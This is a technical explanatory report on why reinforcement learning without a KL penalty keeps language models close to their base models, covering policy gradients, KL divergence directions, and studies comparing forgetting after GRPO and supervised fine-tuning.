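# Why reinforcement learning without a KL penalty keeps language models close to the base model

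## Policy gradient training, the KL penalty and what "close" means

Most large language models go through reinforcement learning late in training, after they have learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure marks them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. For years developers also subtracted a penalty from the score. This penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It was meant to keep the model from producing repetitive or garbled text that happens to score well. Strong optimization can lead to such text because few scoring procedures measure answer quality perfectly.

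In 2025 many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty. Researchers who compared the trained models with their starting points reported that the outputs had often changed little, that most stored weights were unchanged, and that the models had kept skills outside the training task better than models trained to imitate fixed answers do. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective refers to the starting model, so something else must explain why the trained model stays close to it.

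### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual treatment of language models, in which the entire response is one action and earns a single reward R(x, y). The base model, π0, is the policy at the start of the reinforcement learning stage, even if it has already been fine-tuned.

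The reward can come from a second neural network trained to predict human preferences. The reasoning work most relevant here instead uses a verifiable reward, which comes from checking the response. In Lambert's example, the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response and returns 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise.

Training should raise the average reward, J = E[R(x, y)], where y is a draw from π. The average is a sum over all possible responses of π(y|x) R(x, y), and its gradient with respect to the weights contains ∇π(y|x). Since ∇π = π ∇ log π, the sum turns back into an average over the model's own samples:

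∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)].

In the policy gradient, the vector ∇ log π(y|x) points in the direction in weight space that makes y more probable, and the reward sets how far to move. In practice, the optimizer samples responses, computes this vector for each, multiplies it by the response's reward, and adds up the results.

Raw rewards give a noisy estimate of the gradient, so practitioners subtract a baseline b that depends only on the prompt. This does not change the expected gradient, because the probabilities sum to one and E[b ∇ log π] is therefore zero. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage A(x, y), which measures how much higher a response scores than the model's typical response to that prompt, and the gradient becomes E[A(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)]. The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

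The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and then used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the policy gradient.

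### Where the training responses come from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same vector ∇ log π(y|x) on responses that somebody else wrote. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

- SFT: −E[log π(y|x)], with y from a fixed set of responses;
- policy gradient: −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], with y from π itself.

Suppose the base model would write a particular correct proof once in a million attempts. SFT on that proof raises its probability immediately, whatever changes to the weights this takes. A policy gradient run that samples a few thousand responses to the prompt will almost certainly never produce the proof, and so cannot reinforce it directly. SFT also only raises the probabilities of the responses it trains on, while the policy gradient lowers the probabilities of responses with a negative advantage.

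Either difference can occur without the other. If a developer samples from the current model, throws away the wrong responses and fine-tunes on the rest, the result is a policy gradient method with A = 1 for correct responses and A = 0 for wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues call it 1–0 Reinforce. It looks like SFT, except that the training data come from the current model.

Data is on-policy to the extent that it matches what the current model would generate. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) includes runs that sample once from the initial model, runs that resample at the start of each epoch, and reinforcement learning runs, which sample at every step. Even reinforcement learning is rarely fully on-policy. Zhang's *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that in large systems, the machines that generate responses use a checkpoint some steps old, and their software computes slightly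 different probabilities from the training software even when the weights are identical.

### Two directions of KL divergence

To say that a trained model stayed close to its base model one needs a measure of distance between distributions. The KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

which is the average, over draws from P, of the log-ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Swapping P and Q changes the answer, since a different distribution then does the averaging.

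Suppose a base model gives answers A, B and C to a prompt with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. After training, one policy almost never gives B, while another gives C much more often than the base model does.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that abandons B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
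| Policy that takes up C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Forward KL means KL(π0 || π), averaged over the base model's outputs. For the policy that nearly stops producing B, it is 0.70 log(0.70/0.98) + 0.29 log(0.29/0.01) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.01), or −0.24 + 0.98 + 0, and the largest term comes from B. Reverse KL means KL(π || π0), averaged over the trained policy's outputs. B contributes little to it, because the trained policy almost never produces B, but it is large for the policy that starts producing C. Forward and reverse KL therefore give different answers about which policy is closer to the base model.

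In the extreme case with verifiable rewards, a policy is always right and gives every wrong response probability zero. If the base model is sometimes wrong, the policy's forward KL from it is infinite, while its reverse KL can be modest. Actual language models never reach probability zero, but their forward KL grows without limit as the probability of wrong responses approaches zero.

Papers use "forward KL" and "reverse KL" differently, so readers need to check the formula. Shenfeld and colleagues use the terms as above. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, do the opposite and call KL(π0 || π) the "reverse KL". In *Retaining by Doing*, SFT minimizes a "forward KL" and reinforcement learning a "reverse KL", but both are measured against the target policy that training is meant to reach, not the base model. *CPGD* (2025) uses "forward KL"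 for the divergence between the previous version of the policy and the current one.

Whether a trained model counts as "close" to its base model can also depend on whether KL is measured per token or per response. The KL between two distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the KLs between their next-token distributions at each position. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) writes this as the response length times the mean per-token KL. Over 4,000 tokens, a mean per-token KL of only 0.001 nats adds up to 4 nats. A typical response from the trained model is then about 55 times as probable under that model as under the base model.

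The direction of the KL also determines which model must write the text used to compute it. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) and *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) both show by derivation that the partial responses at which next-token distributions are compared must come from the KL's first argument. Whole-response forward KL therefore needs text from the base model, and reverse KL needs text from the trained model. Averaging the token-level KL(π0 || π) over the trained model's own responses gives neither quantity.

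### The penalized objective and its optimum

The standard penalty uses the reverse direction. Training maximizes

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π || π0),

where the coefficient β sets the price of moving away. The reference model need not be π0, though it usually is the model at the start of the stage, as *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes.

This objective has an exact solution. Let q(y) = π0(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting q into the definition of KL gives

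KL(π || q) = KL(π || π0) − E[R]/β + log Z,

and multiplying by −β and rearranging gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || q). Only the last term depends on π, and it is largest when π = q. The best policy is the base model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(R/β) and then renormalized. If the network cannot represent q exactly, the best it can do is the policy nearest to q in KL(π || q), as Dymetman shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

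The base model in the earlier example gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Here A is wrong and gets a reward of 0, while B and C are correct and get a reward of 1. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of each correct answer by e² ≈ 7.4 before normalization, so the optimal probabilities are 0.24, 0.73 and 0.03. Accuracy rises from 30% to 76%, but B is still 29 times as probable as C. Lowering β raises accuracy further without changing that ratio. As β approaches 0, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on being correct.

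When β is exactly zero, however, a policy that always answers B, one that always answers C, and every mixture of the two all score a perfect 1. The objective has the same value for all fully correct policies, including those that keep the base model's proportions and those that have collapsed onto one rare answer. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy. If training without a penalty ends at a policy near the base model, that must be due to the training procedure rather than the objective.

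The code in a training library may also not implement the KL penalty as written in the formula. Many implementations estimate the KL from samples and use automatic differentiation to compute the gradient of the estimate. Tang and Munos derived the expected gradients this produces. For the plain estimate, log(π/π0), the expected gradient is zero, so the penalty adds noise without moving the model toward the base model on average. For the lower-variance estimate common in GRPO code, log(π/π0) + π0/π − 1, the expected gradient for a single distribution is that of KL(π0 || π) rather than KL(π || π0). When this estimate is summed over the tokens of a sampled response, its expected gradient is not that of any whole-response KL.

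The optimum under a penalty in that other direction is βπ0/(λ − R), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that an order-preserving transformation of the reward can always convert one kind of penalty into the other. With a 1-or-0 reward, both optima multiply the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so switching directions is equivalent to changing β. Confusing the two directions therefore does less damage with verifiable rewards than with graded ones, at least for a model flexible enough to reach the optimum. Using the estimate with zero expected gradient is worse, because the experimenter would report a penalized run that in effect had no penalty.

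### A fixed anchor and a limit on each step

GRPO and PPO, the older method it descends from, also use clipping, which discourages large policy changes within a batch but is easily mistaken for a constraint that keeps the policy near the base model. After sampling a batch of responses, the optimizer may take several gradient steps on it. Let π_old be the policy that generated the batch and ρ the ratio π/π_old for a sampled token. Clipping removes the token's gradient once ρ rises above 1 + ε for a positive advantage or falls below 1 − ε for a negative one. For the next batch, π_old is the updated policy, so the limit applies to changes from that policy, not from the base model. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise by 20% in each of twenty batches, from 0.02 to 0.77, without clipping ever removing its gradient.

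Clipping can also have no effect. Lambert points out that many runs take one gradient step per batch, so ρ is still 1 when the optimizer computes the gradient and no token reaches the limit. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, by contrast takes 16 steps per batch. The open Tülu 3 models took 4 at the two smaller sizes and 1 at the largest.

Some methods use a KL term that likewise limits each step. *CPGD* penalizes divergence from the previous policy, and Zhang's method penalizes divergence from the checkpoint that generated the data. Such a term does little to hold a model near its starting point, as the optimum formula shows. If each round ends exactly at its own optimum, it multiplies the current policy by exp(R/β), so after k rounds the policy is proportional to π0 exp(kR/β). Twenty rounds at β = 0.5 therefore give the same policy as one round with a fixed anchor at β = 0.025. Some designs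 fall in between, such as *EMA Policy Gradient*, whose anchor is a moving average of the model. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists the previous policy, the initial fine-tuned model and other priors as possible references, so "KL-regularized" alone doesn't specify what the model is tied to. In this report, "KL-free" means that no term ties the model to a fixed base (β = 0), whether or not something limits each step.

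Many 2025 reasoning recipes are KL-free by that definition. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four works that report better performance without KL regularization, and Lambert observes that many adaptations of older code for reasoning turn the penalty off.

### Outputs, weights and skills

The statement that such models "stay close" bundles together claims that need different measurements.

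The claim about outputs is that π and π0 assign similar probabilities to responses. KL divergence measures how much these probabilities differ, but a KL value is hard to interpret without knowing its direction, whether it is per token or per response, and which prompts it was measured on. The prompts matter because a model can be almost unchanged on cooking questions but far from its base on the mathematics it trained on.

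The claim about weights concerns the billions of numbers stored in the network. One can measure the total size of the change, or the share of the numbers that are exactly the same before and after, called update sparsity. Neither measure determines how the outputs change, because a small change in a sensitive place can alter many responses, and large changes can cancel out. When Shenfeld and colleagues compared weight changes with forgetting, they found some large changes that left the model's old skills intact and some small ones that made it lose old skills.

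Users would notice whether a model keeps its old skills, which researchers measure with benchmarks unrelated to the training task. A drop in those scores is called forgetting. The one firm connection between forgetting and KL is an upper bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average score on a set of old prompts can fall by at most the square root of half the whole-response KL, measured on those same prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* includes a bound of this type, and its title contradicts the claim that RL preserves old skills. A KL of 0.02 nats limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, which long responses easily reach, the limit is 100 points and the bound is useless. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task, where the bound doesn't apply, so any link between their measurement and forgetting has to be shown by experiment.

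## How much models forget after KL-free reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning

A model may forget less only because it learned less, so a fair comparison of two training methods must measure how much of its old skills the model loses under each one for the same gain on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues designed their experiments this way. They also set β = 0 in all of their language-model and robot runs, so their results are the most direct evidence on KL-free training.

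### Old skills against new-task accuracy at β = 0

The researchers trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on math questions, on chemistry questions, and on ToolAlpaca, a dataset that requires the model to write correct calls to software tools. SFT and GRPO used the same prompts. In the GRPO runs, the model wrote 64 responses to each prompt and received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the trained models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common-sense inference (HellaSwag and Winogrande), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), academic knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and Python programming (HumanEval).

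The math dataset had only final answers, so for SFT the researchers used DeepSeek R1 to generate up to 16 solutions per question and kept one that reached the right answer. This produced training solutions for 96% of the questions. They did the same for chemistry with OpenAI's GPT-4o and got solutions for every question. The SFT model was therefore trained to imitate much stronger models with their own writing styles.

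A bad learning rate can ruin either method, so a single run of each would have shown little. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate from 1e-5 to 9e-5 for SFT and from 1e-5 to 5e-5 for GRPO, along with other settings, and plotted each trained model's accuracy on the new task against its performance on the old benchmarks. They kept the models within two accuracy points of the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures, and fitted a curve to them for each method. The settings they list allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for GRPO, so if they ran them all, SFT had the advantage of a wider search.

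The GRPO curve is nearly flat because performance on the old benchmarks hardly changed as new-task accuracy rose. The SFT curve falls, and on math even small gains came with a sharp loss of old skills. On chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their old abilities at modest new-task accuracy but lost them quickly as accuracy rose further.

The robot experiment had the same outcome. In simulation, the researchers trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, to pick up a can placed at any of 100 positions. They then checked whether it could still open and close drawers. For SFT, they collected ten successful attempts per position from RT-1, an older robot model. For reinforcement learning, OpenVLA made five attempts per position in each round. Both methods improved its grasping, but only SFT made it worse at opening and closing drawers.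 On a text benchmark, a model's score can fall because it formats its answers differently, but that is very unlikely to explain the result here.

### Gains and drops in Llama and Qwen models

*Retaining by Doing*, by Howard Chen and colleagues at Princeton, reports results for more models. The group trained instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each run had one target task, which was IFEval, MMLU, or Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The group then tested the model on the other two tasks, the MATH benchmark, and two safety benchmarks. The gain is the rise in accuracy on the target task. The drop is the average fall across the other tests, so a negative drop is an improvement. For SFT, the group used only correct answers generated by Llama 3.3 70B.

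For the two larger models, the results in percentage points were as follows. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient without a baseline.

| Model and target task | SFT: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
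| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Averaged over the six rows, scores on other tasks fell by 25 points after SFT and by less than half a point after GRPO. SFT gained more than GRPO on IFEval, so some of its drop on other tasks there may be a tradeoff for higher accuracy. That can't explain the Llama run on MMLU, where SFT gained less than GRPO and lost 38.5 points on other tasks.

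Chen's group also ran AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's. The Llama 8B model won 41.6% of comparisons before training, 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown, and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. Qwen 7B won 36.5%, 34.6%, and 0.4%, respectively. The SFT models had probably begun to treat every prompt as a puzzle, since training on 10,000 arithmetic puzzles is unlikely to have wiped out all ability to hold a conversation.

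*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) supports that reading. According to the paper, SFT on a narrow range of data changes a model's outputs quickly and its internal representations slowly. Before the representations have changed much, a skill can disappear from the outputs but return under a different prompt. A benchmark drop after SFT is therefore an upper estimate of what the model has lost, though a user with an ordinary prompt gets the bad answer whether or not the skill is lost.

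Some of the damage, however, is to the models' internal representations. Shenfeld and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to their trained models and compared these representations with the base model's, using a similarity score that is close to 1 when two models group the paragraphs in the same way. At similar new-task accuracy, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

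### What the KL penalty contributes

The GRPO column in the table comes from runs with a KL penalty (β = 0.05), so by itself it doesn't show how much models forget without one. *Retaining by Doing* tested this separately by running GRPO again with β = 0. The trade-off between gain and drop stayed about the same for every combination of model and task except Llama models trained on IFEval. That was also the combination where GRPO caused the most forgetting with the penalty.

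Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, removed the KL penalty in a harder setting. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, on seven visual question-answering tasks one after another, then tested it on all seven. With GRPO, the final average accuracy was 60.0% with the penalty (β = 0.01) and 59.5% without it.

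That near-tie makes dropping the penalty look safer than it was, because the average leaves out failed training attempts. On the last three tasks, the KL-free training became unstable, and the researchers had to restart it several times from the previous task's checkpoint before it converged. They also tested the models on POPE, which measures whether a model claims to see objects that are not in the picture. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the KL-free model's score fell from 86.6 to 74.2, while the penalized model's rose to 88.5. When the prompt asked for a direct answer, the KL-free model's score rose from 82.2 to 87.6.

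*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* reports that GRPO's KL penalty did not reduce forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. The three groups' results are compatible. The penalty can keep a long run from breaking down, but it is not the main reason models trained with GRPO keep their old skills.

### Fresh samples or negative examples

Without the KL penalty, GRPO still differs from SFT in two ways. It uses on-policy data, and it uses negative examples, which are wrong responses that training makes less probable. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these two features by comparing four training objectives on the chemistry task. GRPO has both features, SFT has neither, 1–0 Reinforce has only on-policy data, and SimPO has only negative examples. SimPO raises the probability of good answers relative to bad ones, and in this experiment both kinds of answers came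 from other models.

1–0 Reinforce kept old skills about as well as GRPO, and SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. Forgetting therefore depended much more on whether the training data came from the model itself than on whether it included negative examples. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, also ended closer to the base model in KL. The experiment covered only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model, so it needed repeating.

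The REINFORCE column in the table partly repeats the 1–0 Reinforce experiment, because with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, REINFORCE also gives wrong answers a weight of zero. Its average drop over the six rows is 1.5 points, far below that of SFT. But REINFORCE also learned the new tasks slowly. On Countdown, Llama gained 7.5 points with it and 60.4 with GRPO, so the small drop is weak evidence that REINFORCE itself prevents forgetting.

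Llama on IFEval is a better test, because REINFORCE and GRPO produced almost equal gains there. Llama's scores on old skills fell by 7.7 points after REINFORCE, 3.4 after GRPO and 27.8 after SFT, though it also learned more from SFT. *Retaining by Doing* concludes that the advantage estimate mainly affects how much the model learns, and that on-policy data prevents the forgetting. The MMLU and Countdown rows fit that conclusion well, but on IFEval, GRPO's advantage estimate may also have protected some old skills.

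To test how fresh the samples have to be, Chen's group used Self-SFT, in which the initial model writes five answers to each prompt and then trains for two epochs on the correct ones. The forgetting was severe even though the answers came from the model itself and not a stronger teacher, so training on text in the model's own style is not enough to prevent it. When the group trained Llama 1B on MMLU, scores on other tasks fell by 34.6 points with Self-SFT, 28.9 with SFT on the 70B model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. For Qwen 1.5B trained on Countdown, the drops were 19.5, 29.5 and 0.9, respectively.

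The group then had the model write new answers at the start of every epoch, a procedure it calls Iterative-SFT. It trained both Qwen models this way on IFEval and MMLU until target accuracy matched that of ordinary SFT, and forgetting was mild or absent. Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT use the same training loss and the same rule for keeping answers. They differ in how recently the model wrote the answers and in the number of training rounds, though the difference in rounds should have made forgetting worse.

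Averaged over a model's own current samples, ∇ log π is zero. This property, which allows a baseline, also helps to explain why the age of the samples should matter so much. Once the model answers a prompt correctly every time, training on fresh correct samples no longer pushes it in any particular direction. But training on stored samples continues to lower the loss by making their exact wordings more probable, long after the model has learned to get the answer right.

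Answers saved from a GRPO run are partly on-policy, because successive versions of the model in that run generated them, but the new model that trains on them did not. When Chen's group used them for SFT, the new model gained slightly less than the GRPO model had and forgot slightly more. A developer who has already done one reinforcement learning run can apparently give another model most of the benefit through ordinary fine-tuning.

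### The reward-variance explanation

Lai and colleagues, who explain the same gap differently, also measured it. They trained a model on seven tasks in sequence and defined forgetting as the average difference between a task's final accuracy and the best accuracy it reached during the sequence. It was −10.4 points for SFT and −2.3 for GRPO. Accuracy on ScienceQA, the first task, fell from 95.2% to 76.1% under SFT and from a peak of 95.6% to 93.0% under GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, accuracy fell from 47.5% to 30.6% under SFT. Training on all seven tasks at once still lowered it to 33.2%, so the order of the tasks did not cause the drop.

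Their explanation starts from how much a single update g disturbs old tasks. They define the forgetting risk of the update as gᵀFg, where F is the Fisher information matrix of the old tasks. F is large in those directions of weight space where a small change alters the model's outputs on old prompts. Under some technical assumptions they derive

expected risk of an RL update = Var(r) × risk of an SFT update + error,

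where Var(r) is the variance of the reward across the model's responses to the prompt. If the model succeeds with probability p, that variance is p(1 − p). It is at most 0.25, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.09. Reinforcement learning updates would then disturb old tasks no more than a quarter as much as SFT updates do, leaving the error term aside, and less still on prompts where the model is already sure of itself.

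Shenfeld and colleagues take Lai's account to be about learning from negative examples, and object that 1–0 Reinforce retains old skills without them. Chen's group takes it to be about a particular advantage estimate, and objects that REINFORCE also retains old skills but doesn't use one. These results also count against Lai's formula. Without a baseline, the factor multiplying the SFT risk is p, not p(1 − p). This factor approaches 1 as the model masters the task, so the protection against forgetting should wear off, but in these experiments it didn't.

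Lai's own results also cast doubt on the idea that reward variance protects old tasks. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the average squared advantage 1 and cancels the variance factor. RLOO, which the study also tested, subtracts the mean reward of the other responses but does not divide, so it keeps the factor. If reward variance protected old tasks, RLOO should have forgotten much less than GRPO, but the figures were close, at −2.1 for RLOO and −2.3 for GRPO.

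The formula also describes a single update, whereas forgetting accumulates over all the updates a method needs to reach a given accuracy. The experiment was not designed to isolate a cause either, since SFT used a learning rate of 1e-5 and the reinforcement learning methods used 1e-6. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, SFT finished at 62.2% and GRPO at 41.3%. GRPO may have forgotten less partly because it took smaller steps and learned less.

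### Whether gentler fine-tuning closes the gap

The same suspicion applies more widely. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning did in every layer, and suggests that reinforcement learning might cause more forgetting than SFT if it made the larger changes. The sweep by Shenfeld and colleagues partly addresses this, because the gap remained when the two methods used overlapping learning rates. But their lowest SFT rate in the language-model runs was 1e-5, and people who defend SFT often mean training at lower rates. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Jiacheng Lin and colleagues titled *SFT doesn't always hurt general capabilities*, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites evidence that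 low rates partly reduce forgetting.

The learning rate seems to explain part of the forgetting in SFT. When Chen's group lowered the Self-SFT learning rate from 1e-4 to 1e-5, the model forgot less but never reached the same target accuracy, even after ten epochs instead of two. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), SFT at a low learning rate did learn its task. Accuracy on iGSM, a set of synthetic math problems, rose from 14–23% to 93–97% across three model sizes. General performance still fell at every size, from 45.2% to 37.4% in one case and by about 8 points in the others. These losses are far smaller than the worst SFT losses above, but larger than under GRPO, where performance stayed flat.

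Changing the data has worked better than slowing the training. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the tokens in ordinary SFT data with tokens that the model generates itself. The SFT data contains many tokens where the model confidently predicted something else. Such tokens are rare in the model's own output, almost by definition. When the researchers left them out of the loss, forgetting nearly disappeared on their benchmarks. They conclude that the harm comes from training the model to produce text that contradicts its confident predictions, not from SFT itself. This fits the on-policy explanation well, since leaving those tokens out makes the training data more like the model's own output.

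The choice of teacher also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes SFT of two students, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma forgot across a much wider range of benchmarks than the Qwen student. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions outside the training task, the Qwen student even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the Qwen student's better results to its match with the teacher. However, Gemma had already been instruction-tuned and the Qwen student had not, so Gemma also had more acquired behavior to lose.

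Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports a more closely controlled comparison. The company trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents and mixed in ordinary chat examples to preserve its skills as an assistant. Chat answers written by Qwen3-8B itself preserved those skills better than answers written by Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family. If text from such a closely related model causes extra forgetting, DeepSeek R1's solutions presumably caused a lot of it in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The size of the gap that Shenfeld and colleagues measured therefore depends in part on their choice of teachers. But self-SFT shows that a large gap can open without any outside teacher, at least at high learning rates.

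Larger models also forgot after SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their SFT runs on chemistry with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The bigger models started from higher scores but lost old skills in the same way as they approached high accuracy. In the Princeton study, Qwen 1.5B lost 29.5 points after SFT on Countdown, and Qwen 7B lost 29.2. These models are all small by current standards, and neither study tested whether the gap between RL and SFT persists in the largest ones.

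### Tasks on which reinforcement learning also forgets

Several papers from 2026 also find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, and add that it learns more slowly. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* uses jigsaw puzzles, chosen because they are absent from the pretraining data. SFT taught Qwen2.5-VL models the puzzles quickly but damaged their prior knowledge, while reinforcement learning took longer and preserved it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found the same tradeoff with Qwen 2.5 3B on science questions. It also examined circuits, groups of internal components that together carry out a function, and found that more of them stayed intact after reinforcement learning than after SFT. When a study stops both methods after the same amount of training, the comparison favors the slower method because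 it has learned less, so the curves at matched accuracy are stronger evidence.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* reports the clearest contrary result. Standard reinforcement learning on a sequence of five visual reasoning tasks made the model forget earlier tasks badly, as SFT did. The paper argues that the tasks in earlier work were too familiar. The datasets that Lai and colleagues used came out two to seven years before the model they trained, so the model had probably seen similar material in pretraining. The new sequence uses tasks published between May and October 2025, including medical images, navigation and financial charts. The researchers picked tasks on which the model, before fine-tuning, scored poorly and gave the correct answers low probability.

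*Retaining by Doing* reports a similar result in a small simulation, where the model is a mixture of two bell curves, one representing old knowledge and the other the new task. On-policy training moved the new-task curve to its target and left the old curve largely in place, while training on fixed samples from the target pulled probability away from the old curve. When the researchers moved the target farther away, on-policy training started to damage the old curve too. When a single bell curve had to represent both old knowledge and the new task, on-policy training did slightly worse, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge, compared with 0.64 for training on fixed samples.

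The losses on the five new tasks may have occurred because those tasks are far from what the model already does. When the base model already gets a task right some of the time, training only has to make those correct responses more common. An unfamiliar task requires larger changes, wherever the samples come from. The jigsaw result shows that a model can learn a new task without forgetting, but that was a single task, and damage can build up over a sequence of tasks.

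On-policy samples can also fail to protect a model from forgetting when the training signal on them is different. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes a response, and a second copy of the model, the teacher, corrects it token by token. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a version in which only the teacher is given a worked demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues reported in 2026 that this reduces forgetting. *Denser neq Better* found that a related method sped up learning within the training domain but did not prevent forgetting, and could collapse on material from outside that domain. The student's text is on-policy in such methods, but the corrections can push the student toward tokens it would hardly ever choose, whereas a reward of 1 or 0 can only make the model's own responses more or less likely.

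## Whether divergence from the base model predicts forgetting

In the chemistry experiment, the on-policy methods that kept old skills also stayed closer to the base model in KL. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the closeness explains the retention. They propose an "empirical forgetting law", according to which the amount of forgetting depends on

E[KL(π0(·|x) || π(·|x))], averaged over prompts x from the new task.

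The training method then affects forgetting only through this one number. The law is practical because the formula does not involve the old tasks. A developer already has the new prompts but could never assemble prompts for everything a language model can do. The law is also surprising for this reason, since the bound given earlier relates the loss on a set of prompts only to the KL on those same prompts. That bound allows a model to change greatly on chemistry while not changing at all on programming.

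### One curve for every method in a small network

Training language models to convergence hundreds of times would take too much compute, so the group looked for the law in a small image classifier. The group's new task, ParityMNIST, uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network may answer with any digit of the same parity as the one shown, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. As with a math problem that has many valid solutions, the network can be perfectly accurate in many different ways. The old task is FashionMNIST, in which the network sorts pictures of clothing into ten categories.

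The network has three layers and 785 inputs: 784 pixels and a flag that is +1 for digits and −1 for clothing. Both tasks use the same ten outputs. The researchers pretrained the network on 500 images from each dataset, drawing each digit's label at random from the five correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and tested it on clothing.

The experiment compared GRPO without a penalty, GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.1, and SFT on three sets of labels. The first set labels every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The second uses 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The third is an "oracle" set, described below. Each method ran with 15 learning rates, two learning-rate schedules, and one or two epochs. This gave about 500 results per method, including checkpoints saved during training. The listed settings allow only 60 separate runs per method, so most of the results come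 from different points in the same runs.

GRPO again forgot less than SFT on the arbitrary labels, so the gap is not specific to large language models. In a plot of forgetting against forward KL, the results of all the methods fell along a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

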